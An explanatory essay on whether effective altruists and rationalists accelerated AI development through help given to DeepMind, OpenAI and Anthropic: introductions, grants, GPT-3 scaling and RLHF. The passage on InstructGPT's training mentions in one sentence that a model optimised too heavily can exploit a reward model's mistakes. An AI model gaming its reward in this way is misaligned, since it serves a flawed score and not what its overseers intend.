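# Did effective altruists and rationalists speed up the AI race? DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

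## The charge and the people it concerns

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and reducing the risk from advanced AI is one of its main causes. The rationalists are a community that grew up around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong, the forum he started in about 2009. Members of both movements were among the first to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities across the board, could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Members and people close to them also helped three companies, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, get started, raise money and build stronger models. All three now work at the frontier, meaning on the most capable models that exist at a given time. Critics, many of them insiders, say the movements sped up the development of the technology they feared.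 Others reply that somebody would have built these systems anyway, or that the world is safer when some of the people building them are worried about the risks.

### Two movements and three companies

EA took shape at about the same time as LessWrong. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who is one of the movements' harshest critics, calls EA a sibling of rationalism in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), and the two have always shared many members. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, the largest EA-aligned funder (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, some of them at AI companies. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by one of its grantmakers, a quarter named a university group among the four biggest influences on their careers, a fifth named the EA career-advice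 organisation 80,000 Hours, and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the sample was ad hoc and people who answer a funder's survey may think first of that funder's projects, but the mix of EA and rationalist influences is probably real.

The same grantmaker recounts how Neel Nanda came to AI research through both communities. Nanda read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel at 14 and found LessWrong and EA through it. He joined the EA group at Cambridge, took a careers call with 80,000 Hours, interned at DeepMind, accepted a job at Anthropic and is now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind. *EA Survey 2022* found that fewer people than before had first heard of EA through LessWrong or the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, and more had heard of it through 80,000 Hours or a local group.

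Nanda went into alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more. Much of the dispute is about how far a company that sells AI can keep these two kinds of work separate, which can't be determined from a list of the EAs it employs.

The three companies have different ties to the movements:

- **DeepMind** (2010). Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it. Legg had been writing on Yudkowsky's mailing list and on LessWrong, and Yudkowsky's circle helped the founders to reach their first investors.
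- **OpenAI** (2015). Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it after both men had publicly warned about AI, and it later took a grant from Open Philanthropy.
- **Anthropic** (2021). Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded it. Many of its early staff were effective altruists, and much of its first money came from donors close to EA.

The companies' ties to the two movements look stronger or weaker depending on whom one counts. Torres writes of "doomers", a group that includes Musk and Altman because both have said that AI might destroy humanity. Neither man is an obvious member of either movement, although Torres cites a magazine report that Altman once embraced EA. Under a narrower definition, the movements' part in founding OpenAI is limited to the influence of their ideas and a few friendships. Anthropic's ties remain under either definition.

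### Three claims inside the charge

The charge is that EAs and rationalists helped create and strengthen DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic by spreading the idea of AGI and by supplying founders, early money and researchers. According to this charge, powerful AI is therefore arriving sooner or amid fiercer competition than it otherwise would, which has increased the danger that the movements set out to reduce.

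The charge combines three claims, and people who argue about it often shift between them. The claim of influence is that the movements shaped the companies, the claim of acceleration is that AI came sooner because of that influence, and the claim of harm is that the world is worse off because AI came sooner. Someone can accept the first and reject the other two.

Claims about influence are the easy ones to check. Letters, grant records and the memories of those present can mostly settle whether, for example, Yudkowsky introduced a founder to an investor.

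Acceleration is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened if a given person, grant or company had not acted. Nobody can observe this counterfactual. Suppose an investor puts the first million dollars into an AI company. The record of the payment doesn't show whether anyone else would have invested. If nobody else ever would have, the investor made the company possible. If another backer would have invested a year later, the investor brought the company forward by a year, and AI as a whole by a year at most, since other laboratories were working in the meantime. If three other backers were ready to invest at the time, the investor changed who owned the shares and little else.

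The effect also depends on whether one imagines removing a single EA donor, whom another may replace, or the whole movement, which may have no replacement for some time. Each member can therefore truthfully say "someone else would have done it" even while the movement as a whole makes a large difference. In *What just happened?* (2026), the alignment researcher Richard Ngo argues similarly that the people most likely to have done the work instead were often other safety-minded researchers, who were making the same excuse. He adds that counterfactuals are easy to bend, because the future could always have gone many ways and a person with a job to defend can pick the convenient one. That is a good reason to distrust a counterfactual offered by an interested party, but critics still need one, since "they sped it up" is itself a claim about what would otherwise have happened.

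Bringing AI forward is different from adding a competitor, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. A researcher who publishes a useful discovery may bring AI forward without any new company appearing. A new company that only ever matches its rivals may discover nothing early, yet still frighten them into testing their models less. Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017) contains an early version of this worry, that a credible rival close behind DeepMind made DeepMind more dangerous than it was on its own. The two effects also reinforce each other. A race here means that each developer moves faster because the others might get ahead, so an extra competitor can also bring AI forward.

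Whether speeding up AI did harm depends on what one expects AI to do, and on what people would have done with extra time. Someone who expects AGI to be safe and useful will be glad to have it early. Someone who fears it may still think that people would have wasted a delay, or that a delay would have built up an overhang. An overhang is unused room for progress, such as idle computing power, that developers could later take up in one sudden jump. The movements also produced other things besides AI companies. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker's best guess is that groups working on catastrophic risks have been "very positive on net", even after counting serious damage. The grantmaker's job is to fund such groups, however, and the grantmaker mentions the opposing arguments without going through them.

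### How the dispute developed

The first prominent objection came within days of OpenAI's launch in December 2015. OpenAI's founders had said they would make their work available to everyone, so that no single company would control superhuman AI. Scott Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist writers, replied in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) with a story about two inventors. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his machine for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first, and he wins any fair contest because skipping the tests saves time. The only hope is that the best researchers all join Dr. Good and give him a long lead. Publishing the research removes that lead, because Dr. Amoral can download the plans and switch the machine on while Dr. Good is still testing.

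Alexander's argument assumed that AI might leap from feeble to superhuman very quickly and that controlling it would be difficult. He granted that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress proved slow and control easy. He objected mainly to OpenAI's openness and did not accuse it of starting a race. He had gathered from conversations with people in the field that a competition was already "heating up", and he saw OpenAI as a desperate attempt by worried people to catch up. His account is evidence against the view that the race began with OpenAI's founding. It is weaker evidence that the movements played no part in starting the race, because they had also helped DeepMind, which was already five years old.

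Criticism of this kind then stayed rare for seven years. Ngo says there were very few such discussions before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and he can name only a handful: Alexander's post, Hoffman's, one by the researcher Adam Shimi, and a partial defence of OpenAI by Jacob Hilton, who had worked there. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, attributes the silence to fear of offending powerful people and offers himself as an example. When he went back to Shimi's post, he found that he had given it the strongest downvote the site allowed. He thinks he did so because he was scared that the community would alienate OpenAI. His account of his own motives, given years later, can't explain why a whole community stayed quiet, but it carries some weight because it reflects badly on him.

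The passage that most later writers quote dates from early 2023. Oliver Habryka was very much an insider. He had founded the team that revived LessWrong in 2017, as he recalls in *The LessWrong team is now Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021). From August 2021 that team also ran an office in Berkeley for people working on AI risk and related causes, which some 500 to 600 people used at some point. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, which Habryka and Ben Pace published in March 2023, contains the internal messages in which they had explained why they were closing it. Part of the reason was the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's largest donors. Habryka no longer trusted the surrounding community enough to keep helping it grow.

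On the AI companies, Habryka made all three claims in the space of two sentences, with a different degree of confidence in each. He thought that alignment ideas, EA and the rationalists had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would feel better about a world in which none of them existed, though he was "quite uncertain" about that. And it felt to him as if the movements had had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", timelines being the dates by which people expect AI to reach a given level. The explicit doubt follows the remark about whether the companies should exist. The claim about timelines comes as a strong impression, without a figure in months or years. (The sentences are Habryka's own. Pace's messages complain of other things, such as careerism and a lack of new ideas in alignment research.)

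Habryka gave some of the reasoning in an older message, from October 2022. He wrote that people worried about AGI had been responsible for a very large share of the progress towards it, which suggested that they had made a real difference. By itself this inference is weak, because if other researchers would have filled the same jobs, these people could have had little effect despite their large share. Habryka partly answered this by suggesting that people who think about AGI all day are much better at advancing it than the average AI researcher, in which case the replacements would have been slower. He conceded that the gap might instead come from general intelligence or a taste for strange ideas, though he thought that less likely. He also believed that talk about alignment had mostly made people excited about AGI and keener to race. He warned that some of his gloom might be ordinary resentment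 that his social circle had become more professional and less fun.

Habryka had a separate worry about Anthropic. He understood its plan as doing a lot of capabilities research to earn a place among the leading developers, then behaving better than the others. He wrote that without trust in Anthropic's leaders, supporting the company amounted to "adding another player to an AI arms race". This competitor problem would remain even if Anthropic had not changed when AGI would arrive.

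The economist Tyler Cowen quoted Habryka's two sentences the following month in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023). Cowen accepted the influence, called it remarkable and offered congratulations, and said he would give the comments "a different valence". He went further than Habryka by calling the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists in practice, meaning people who want AI to advance faster. His reasoning was partly political. He argued that talk of doomsday belongs to the national security establishment as pensions belong to a particular party, so the more people hear of it, the more power over AI passes to security officials, who are unlikely to use it as the doomsters would wish.

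Habryka and Cowen want opposite things but agree that the acceleration happened. Their agreement doesn't confirm it, because Cowen brought no new evidence about dates. He also wrote that without progress in AI there is no real interest in AI safety, which raises a difficulty for the charge. If he is right, some of the people and money around the leading companies came because AI was already advancing, so their presence is partly a result of the progress that critics blame on them.

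Torres put the charge in its strongest form in June 2024, writing that no group had done more than the doomers to accelerate the race, and that without the doomers there would plausibly be no AGI race at all. Most of the article documents their influence through conferences, investments, friendships and staff. Torres spends only a sentence or two arguing from this influence to the claim that there would otherwise be no race, and does not consider who else might have built an AGI company, or when. Torres is more careful about DeepMind, writing that without Yudkowsky's conference it might not have got off the ground, "or at least not when it did". The conference accelerated the race much less if DeepMind would otherwise have started later than if it would never have started.

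By 2026 insiders were writing histories, including a series of long essays by Ngo on how alignment researchers had come to push capabilities forward. Other LessWrong users replied to him. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), for instance, took Ngo to be describing strategic errors that were potentially fatal but that the community could still correct.

### What the critics disagree about

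These critics have different complaints. Habryka thinks humanity's chances of survival are much better if AGI comes later, so he considers anything that brings it closer correspondingly disastrous. A similar belief has led some people to leave EA. One EA Forum member shared the physicist Max Tegmark's post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* and wrote that they no longer identified with the movement because most of its money and influence seemed to back a race to build superintelligence "safely".

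Ngo, however, says he is not confident that faster AI has been bad for the world. He objects that a community that set out to advance alignment ahead of capabilities did the reverse, and gained power by doing so. He calls producing the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization", and thinks people who habitually do this should not be trusted with great power. Torres does not trust the movements at all. Torres considers the race dangerous, but sees the rationalists and EAs who started it as the greater danger and wants governments to stop listening to them.

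If AGI arrived early and turned out well, Habryka's main complaint would lose most of its force, but Ngo's would keep nearly all of it. If it turned out that the companies would have appeared at about the same time without help from EAs or rationalists, all three critics would have to weaken their claims. That includes Ngo, because EAs and rationalists could not have brought about the opposite of what they wanted if they had made no difference.

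## Introductions, ideas and money behind DeepMind and OpenAI

The best-documented help that the rationalists gave any of the three companies is an introduction at a party in 2010. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, wanted money for DeepMind, a company that would try to build AGI. Yudkowsky introduced him to Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who had co-founded PayPal, and Thiel and his firm became DeepMind's first major investors. The published accounts agree on this but differ on how much persuading Thiel needed, which affects any guess about what would have happened without Yudkowsky.

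### DeepMind's first money

Hassabis reached Yudkowsky through his future co-founder Shane Legg. In 2009 Legg gave a talk predicting superintelligence by about 2030. When an audience member asked how anyone would stop it from threatening humanity, Legg giggled and repeated the question. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*, described the scene to the podcaster Tim Ferriss in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* and said the talk caused DeepMind's founding.

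In Mallaby's account, as relayed in the blog Millicosm's *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's research institute, and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Ben Landau-Taylor notes in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that Thiel was already a donor to the institute. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, sets the meeting with Thiel at a cocktail party in his San Francisco town house. Hassabis had prepared for it for a year and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time).

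In a 2017 talk quoted in Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023), Hassabis said Thiel decided to invest within the first meeting, although the founders still had to convince him that a big technology company could succeed in London. But according to *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, Thiel balked at first. Mallaby gives most of the credit to Luke Nosek, Thiel's partner at Founders Fund. He writes that Thiel was interested but kept his distance, while Nosek offered to fly to London for board meetings and pushed through the deal, which was $2 million for half of DeepMind.

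These versions can be reconciled if Thiel liked the pitch at once, hesitated over London and then let an enthusiastic partner decide. In all of them, Yudkowsky brought about the meeting, but other people decided to invest.

Hassabis might have met Thiel without the summit, since he had picked him out a year in advance and seems unlikely to have given up after missing one party. But the summit was an unusually good place to reach him, because it brought AGI enthusiasts together with a rich man who already paid to hear about AGI. Other investors were scarce. AI programs in 2010 could not reliably recognise a photograph of a cat, and Mallaby says most people thought the plan was nuts. According to a passage of the biography that Ferriss read aloud, the closest Hassabis had come to finding another real investor was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who saw AGI as the search for "God's algorithm".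 If Gammon was the next best prospect, the introduction to Thiel probably made a difference in 2010.

Losing Thiel as an investor would have mattered much less by the end of 2012. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students published a neural network that recognised objects far better than earlier programs. They then auctioned themselves to technology companies. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid, and Google won at $44 million. Metz and colleagues report that Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind before the end of the year. If Hassabis and Legg had not taken other jobs by then, they would have found it far easier to raise $2 million. Two or three years therefore seems a reasonable upper guess for how long losing Thiel would have delayed DeepMind. AI as a whole would have been delayed less, because the Toronto result did not depend on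 DeepMind and was enough to start the bidding by itself.

Landau-Taylor also calls Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major rationalist donor, a "critical early investor" in DeepMind. Correcting a similar claim, Tallinn said that his fund skipped the first round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. The later rounds were not easy to fill. Thiel had lost interest by late 2012, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, and Founders Fund pulled out of leading the third round at the last minute. Tallinn's money may therefore have been more welcome than his 1% stake suggests, but Landau-Taylor doesn't give enough evidence to call it "critical". Google bought DeepMind for $650 million in 2014 and, Mallaby estimates, put close to $10 billion into its research over the following decade.

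### Why Musk and Altman started OpenAI

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when the idea was far outside mainstream opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai" (post reproduced in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted*, 2023).

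Altman was in a position to know, and the part about DeepMind is accurate. Still, he had reasons to say this even if it wasn't true. Yudkowsky was by then one of OpenAI's most alarming critics, and telling a critic that he caused what he is complaining about is an effective way to provoke him. As far as Yudkowsky could remember in December 2022, the two men had also never met. Any influence on the founding must therefore have come through his writing or through other people, which makes Altman's word "critical" hard to check. Altman also thinks about how public moves affect other companies. In an October 2022 email that came out in Musk's lawsuit against him, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, Altman proposed releasing a small language model partly to make it harder for new efforts to get funded.

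An email released in the same lawsuit is better evidence about the founding. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly not, and if it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. Nobody in 2015 had a reason to flatter or embarrass Yudkowsky, and the email doesn't mention him. But it does reflect the worry his movement had spread, since few people ask whether a technology can be stopped unless they have heard that it might be terrible. Altman also saw Google as a rival, and that rivalry is why the worry led to a company.

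Musk's motives were similarly mixed. Metz and colleagues write that he invested in DeepMind after Hassabis warned him, over lunch at SpaceX, that a superintelligent machine could follow humans to Mars, a danger he had never considered. Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* says that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already persuaded Musk that AI was dangerous, and that Hassabis only convinced him Mars would be no refuge. Either way, Musk wanted control over what happened next. He tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, but Google bought it instead. In July 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, which Musk later described as the last straw. In August he hosted the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board at SpaceX, and before the end of the year he and Altman had launched a competitor, OpenAI. According to the LessWrong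 *Book review*, Hassabis felt double-crossed.

The rationalists also contributed less directly to OpenAI's founding, by helping DeepMind get started. OpenAI was largely a reaction to Google's ownership of DeepMind. Without DeepMind, Musk would not have lost a company to Page and might have had no grievance. But Page would still have held his views about digital life, and Google would still have had its own AI laboratory and Hinton.

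It is harder to find somebody else who would have founded OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told Bloomberg people in 2014 were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. This is again Altman's own account, and founders often say that everyone doubted them, but it fits what Mallaby says about DeepMind's search for money. Large companies were already paying for AI research in 2015, but independent laboratories that openly aimed at AGI were much rarer, and the people prepared to start one had mostly been reading about superintelligence.

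Yudkowsky takes no pride in any of this. He has written on Twitter that nothing else Musk has done could make up for the damage that OpenAI's launch did to humanity's chances of survival. In his view, Musk destroyed an emerging spirit of cooperation by turning AI into a contest over who would own it. This is partly right, because Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single careful team, and OpenAI's launch ended that hope. But companies had been bidding against each other for those researchers since 2012, so the cooperation can't have been very strong. Yudkowsky's complaint also doesn't address who had persuaded Musk that AI was worth fighting over.

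### Whether warnings recruit builders

In the governance magazine *Palladium*, Landau-Taylor offers a general explanation for these episodes. The case for fearing AI depends on the premise that people can build a superintelligence and that it would be supremely powerful. An ambitious listener may accept that premise but reject the conclusion. Some entrepreneurs who hear that a machine could soon decide humanity's future will want to build it themselves, especially if they consider themselves more responsible than whoever else might. Landau-Taylor says he raised this objection in 2013 with two leading rationalists, one of them the head of Yudkowsky's institute. Both had heard it before and agreed that their campaign might well make things worse, but neither argued that the benefits would be larger.

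Musk and Altman fit the explanation well. Musk invested in DeepMind after hearing that AI might destroy humanity. DeepMind's founders fit it less well. Metz and colleagues say the founders believed that understanding the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world, but Hassabis had been obsessed with building powerful AI since he was 17, in about 1993, long before anyone in Yudkowsky's circle could have warned him about it. The warnings did not give him the idea for the project, though they may have given him a reason to think well of it. Page fits worst, because he dismissed the danger and bought DeepMind after watching its software play Atari games.

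The examples are also a biased sample. Nobody counts the entrepreneurs who heard the warnings and decided to stay out of AI, because they did not found famous companies. Landau-Taylor also doesn't count the people who went into alignment research because of the warnings and would otherwise have done something unrelated.

In the podcast episode *EP 7*, one speaker recalls that between DeepMind's sale and OpenAI's founding, AI researchers felt threatened by Yudkowsky and Bostrom because they expected the two men's warnings to hurt funding. The researchers were badly wrong about funding, but their fear suggests that the recruiting effect was less obvious at the time than Landau-Taylor remembers.

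Enthusiasm alone might have drawn as much interest to AGI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had been promising superintelligence to large audiences for years, mostly as good news. Zack Davis, a rationalist writer, argued to the journalist Cade Metz in 2025 that Kurzweil's version never caught on in the same way because it sounded like religion, whereas Yudkowsky's came with a theory of reasoning that engineers found credible. If Davis is right, Yudkowsky would have been hard to replace as a source of interest in AGI. This supports Landau-Taylor's view of Yudkowsky's influence, though it attributes that influence more to the arguments around his warning than to the fear itself. Landau-Taylor's explanation is strong for OpenAI but weak for DeepMind and Google.

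### The 2017 grant

The largest direct grant from an EA funder to OpenAI came in March 2017, when OpenAI was fifteen months old and still a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this larger grant.

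Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the extra research the money would fund. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations trying to build transformative AI and capable of doing so, and it named OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research. In its published reasoning, Open Philanthropy never discussed whether the $30 million might speed OpenAI up.

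It does disclose that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The people best placed to advise Karnofsky on OpenAI worked there, though this doesn't prove that the grant was a mistake.

Open Philanthropy said it was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's funding but did not say how large that share was. Musk claimed in 2023 to have donated about $100 million, but Fortune (2023) noted that others later doubted this figure. OpenAI has since said that he gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million. By those figures, Open Philanthropy's grant was a little over a fifth of all donations.

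Hoffman objected within weeks in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, pointing out that the grant exceeded Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four safety organisations combined, including Yudkowsky's institute, and that it would also take up Karnofsky's time. Some commenters replied that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had been in the field before OpenAI. Another, Andrew Schreiber, thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at Go in 2016, had done far more to start a race by alarming governments in Asia. That is a fair defence of OpenAI, but it is awkward for the rationalists because they had helped DeepMind find its first investor.

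Karnofsky later told an interviewer that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force, and guessed that any company in its place would have cared less about the risks. He said the grant was largely about taking part in early decisions.

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, went further on the EA Forum. After rereading messages from the time and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI wouldn't have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". That is surely right, since OpenAI already existed when it received the grant, but it doesn't answer critics who think the money made OpenAI faster. On that question, he thinks that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit arm sooner,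 or its other backers would have given more. He hopes that taking part slowed things down.

### What $30 million could buy

Another forum user tested this with a model in which research is like drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of being a breakthrough, so the chance of at least one breakthrough in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. With $100 million, OpenAI would have a 63% chance of success, and an extra $30 million would raise it to 73%. With $1 billion, success would already be almost certain, and the extra $30 million would add only about a thousandth of a percentage point.

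Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI laboratory, and watched investors pay for smaller milestones along the way. Without the grant, OpenAI would have needed to raise another $30 million, not $1 billion, and could in theory have drawn on its founders' pledges of up to $1 billion.

The weak part of Moskovitz's reply is the pledges. Actual donations came to about $135 million, which puts OpenAI much closer to the first case in the urn example than to the second. Musk also left in February 2018, less than a year into the grant, and OpenAI suddenly needed new money. Moskovitz's point about investors is stronger. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and if OpenAI had been poorer, it might have sought such a deal earlier, on worse terms.

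The 1% chance per draw is also invented, and the result depends on it. If the chance were 5%, the extra $30 million would raise OpenAI's chance of success by only half a percentage point in the $100 million case, because OpenAI would nearly always have succeeded anyway. At 0.1%, it would add under three points. The urn model also leaves out the possibility that, if OpenAI had missed, Google or someone else would have drawn the same ball a year later.

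Its larger omission is the grant's effects beyond the money itself. A board seat might have made OpenAI more careful, though Moskovitz could not say what Karnofsky achieved beyond making room for safety concerns, and outsiders have little evidence to judge by. The grant also signaled to effective altruists that a respected funder thought well of OpenAI, which may have made them more willing to work there. One defender of the grant guessed that staff with EA motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and that the money's effect was tiny in comparison. The same person doubted that the grant was the reason most of them worked there.

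## Safety researchers' work on larger models and chatbots

If people with EA or rationalist motives sped up AI from inside the companies, they did it mostly through language models, programs that learn to predict text. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo argues that researchers who wanted to make AI safe led much of the work to make these models larger and, later, to turn them into chatbots. They described a good deal of this work as alignment research. Ngo thinks the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning as a result.

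Ngo saw some of this himself. He joined DeepMind in 2018, worked on its safety team, and did research at Cambridge before moving to OpenAI. He knows many of the people he criticises, but several of his claims depend on his memory or on private conversations. He also says he gives less weight than most rationalists do to people's accounts of their own motives. His claims about papers and books are easier to check, and one of the most important is wrong.

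### The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3

Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, pushed to scale it up into GPT-2 and then GPT-3. Scaling means improving a model by training a larger version on more data with more computing power.

His safety argument was that people can't teach a model their values by giving it feedback if the model is too weak to understand what they mean. In 2019 he told Karen Hao, a journalist who later wrote the OpenAI history *Empire of AI*, that he wanted a model strong enough for a "meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Geoffrey Irving led a team at OpenAI that trained language models on human feedback. He told Mallaby more bluntly that the team had struggled to get models to obey instructions, so it decided to make the models stronger.

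henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, quotes Hao's account of what came next. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia V100 chips. OpenAI had already trained a model somewhat larger than GPT-2, but Amodei wanted to use all ten thousand chips on a single new one. Many researchers at OpenAI doubted that it would work, and some thought smaller steps would be more scientific and more predictable. Amodei insisted, other leaders backed him, and the result was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Ngo's understanding is that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China, which has nothing to do with human feedback.

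The safety argument was partly right, since some of the research needed much larger models. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) says he expected more advanced alignment methods to start working on fairly small models, but underestimated the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. As he also points out, though, alignment researchers could have waited for somebody else to build larger models and worked in the meantime on methods that suited small ones. The need for stronger models also doesn't explain why the next model had to use every available chip.

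How much Amodei's insistence mattered depends on who else would have built a model that large. Hao thinks the race to build enormous models could only have started at OpenAI, because of its billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo thinks Hao underrates how quickly computing gets cheaper. A training run that took a whole supercomputer in 2020 would have been affordable for many more laboratories a few years later. One commenter on Ngo's essay estimated that the AI safety community accelerated progress by two to four years at most, because other organisations had been scaling up neural networks since 2012. That is only a guess, but the doubts inside OpenAI make it hard to believe that there was no acceleration. If many of the researchers closest to the project thought it would fail, few outsiders were likely to pay for it right away.

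Mallaby calls the scaling favoured by Amodei, Irving and Christiano the "starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". He is referring to GPT-2, but Christiano told Ngo that he did not support that scale-up. Ngo believes that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI while Irving supported it. If so, Mallaby is right about Amodei and Irving but wrong about Christiano. But Christiano did work on language models at OpenAI, and Ngo has found no public criticism he made of the company while he was there. Ngo thinks Christiano's good reputation therefore helped to justify a strategy he disagreed with.

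### Irving and DeepMind's first large language model

Hassabis and other senior scientists at DeepMind expected AGI to come from agents that learn by acting in a world, and doubted that a program could understand language without experience of the things words refer to. One team, which some colleagues nicknamed the "danger team", was building a huge virtual world called Gaia in which agents would hunt and eat one another. Ngo recalls that in 2018 and 2019 the only people at DeepMind who worked on language did so inside game-like environments.

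Irving then moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. In Mallaby's account, which Ngo quotes, he argued that text contains what humans have learned from the world, so a model can learn it from text. He also knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't disclose this, but he could tell his new colleagues that they were falling behind. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot.

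Irving, a safety researcher, clearly carried a strategy from OpenAI to its main rival, DeepMind. But he probably brought DeepMind's work forward by much less than Amodei brought forward OpenAI's, because GPT-3 came out in 2020 and anyone at DeepMind could then see what scaling had done. Irving's arrival seems to have saved DeepMind months of hesitation.

Ngo remembers colleagues also justifying their work on language models by saying that these were a safer route to AGI than agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to earn rewards. He suspects this reason was insincere, because the same people later applied reinforcement learning to language models. His suspicion seems too strong, because someone can fear an agent that learns everything by pursuing rewards in a simulated world and still accept a little reinforcement learning at the end of training for a model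 that learned nearly everything it knows from human text.

### From human feedback to ChatGPT

That last stage of training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Christiano began working on it full-time at OpenAI in 2017, with Amodei as his manager, and the first experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. Irving's team finished its first project with language models in 2019. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

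1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model gave several answers to the same request, and contractors ranked them. A separate reward model learned to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score.
3. The language model answered fresh requests, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it towards answers with high scores.

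If answers A and B get scores of *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ in step 2, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. In step 3 the researchers also subtracted a penalty whenever the model drifted far from its supervised version, because a model optimized too heavily for the score can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

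Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, spending more on alignment was better value than training larger models. They presented this as good news for alignment, since companies are more likely to adopt a safety method that costs little. But a researcher with no interest in safety would also look for a low-cost way to make a product much more useful, and Ngo says he sees very little difference between this work and what such a researcher would have done.

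John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on WebGPT, which let a GPT model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman justifying it as alignment research, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers with safety motives joined the project. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team at the time says he told everyone involved that the honesty argument was a bad one. One member of the WebGPT team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT kept the question-and-answer format, much of the code and the training on human feedback, but dropped the browsing, which was unreliable.

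By 2022, researchers with safety motives had helped to build chatbots at all three companies. In its first paper, Anthropic proposed using a general language assistant to study alignment, and Ngo observes that its researchers were in effect inventing the thing they wanted to align. Ngo considers this the best single example of safety-minded researchers excusing their work by pointing to one another.

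### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

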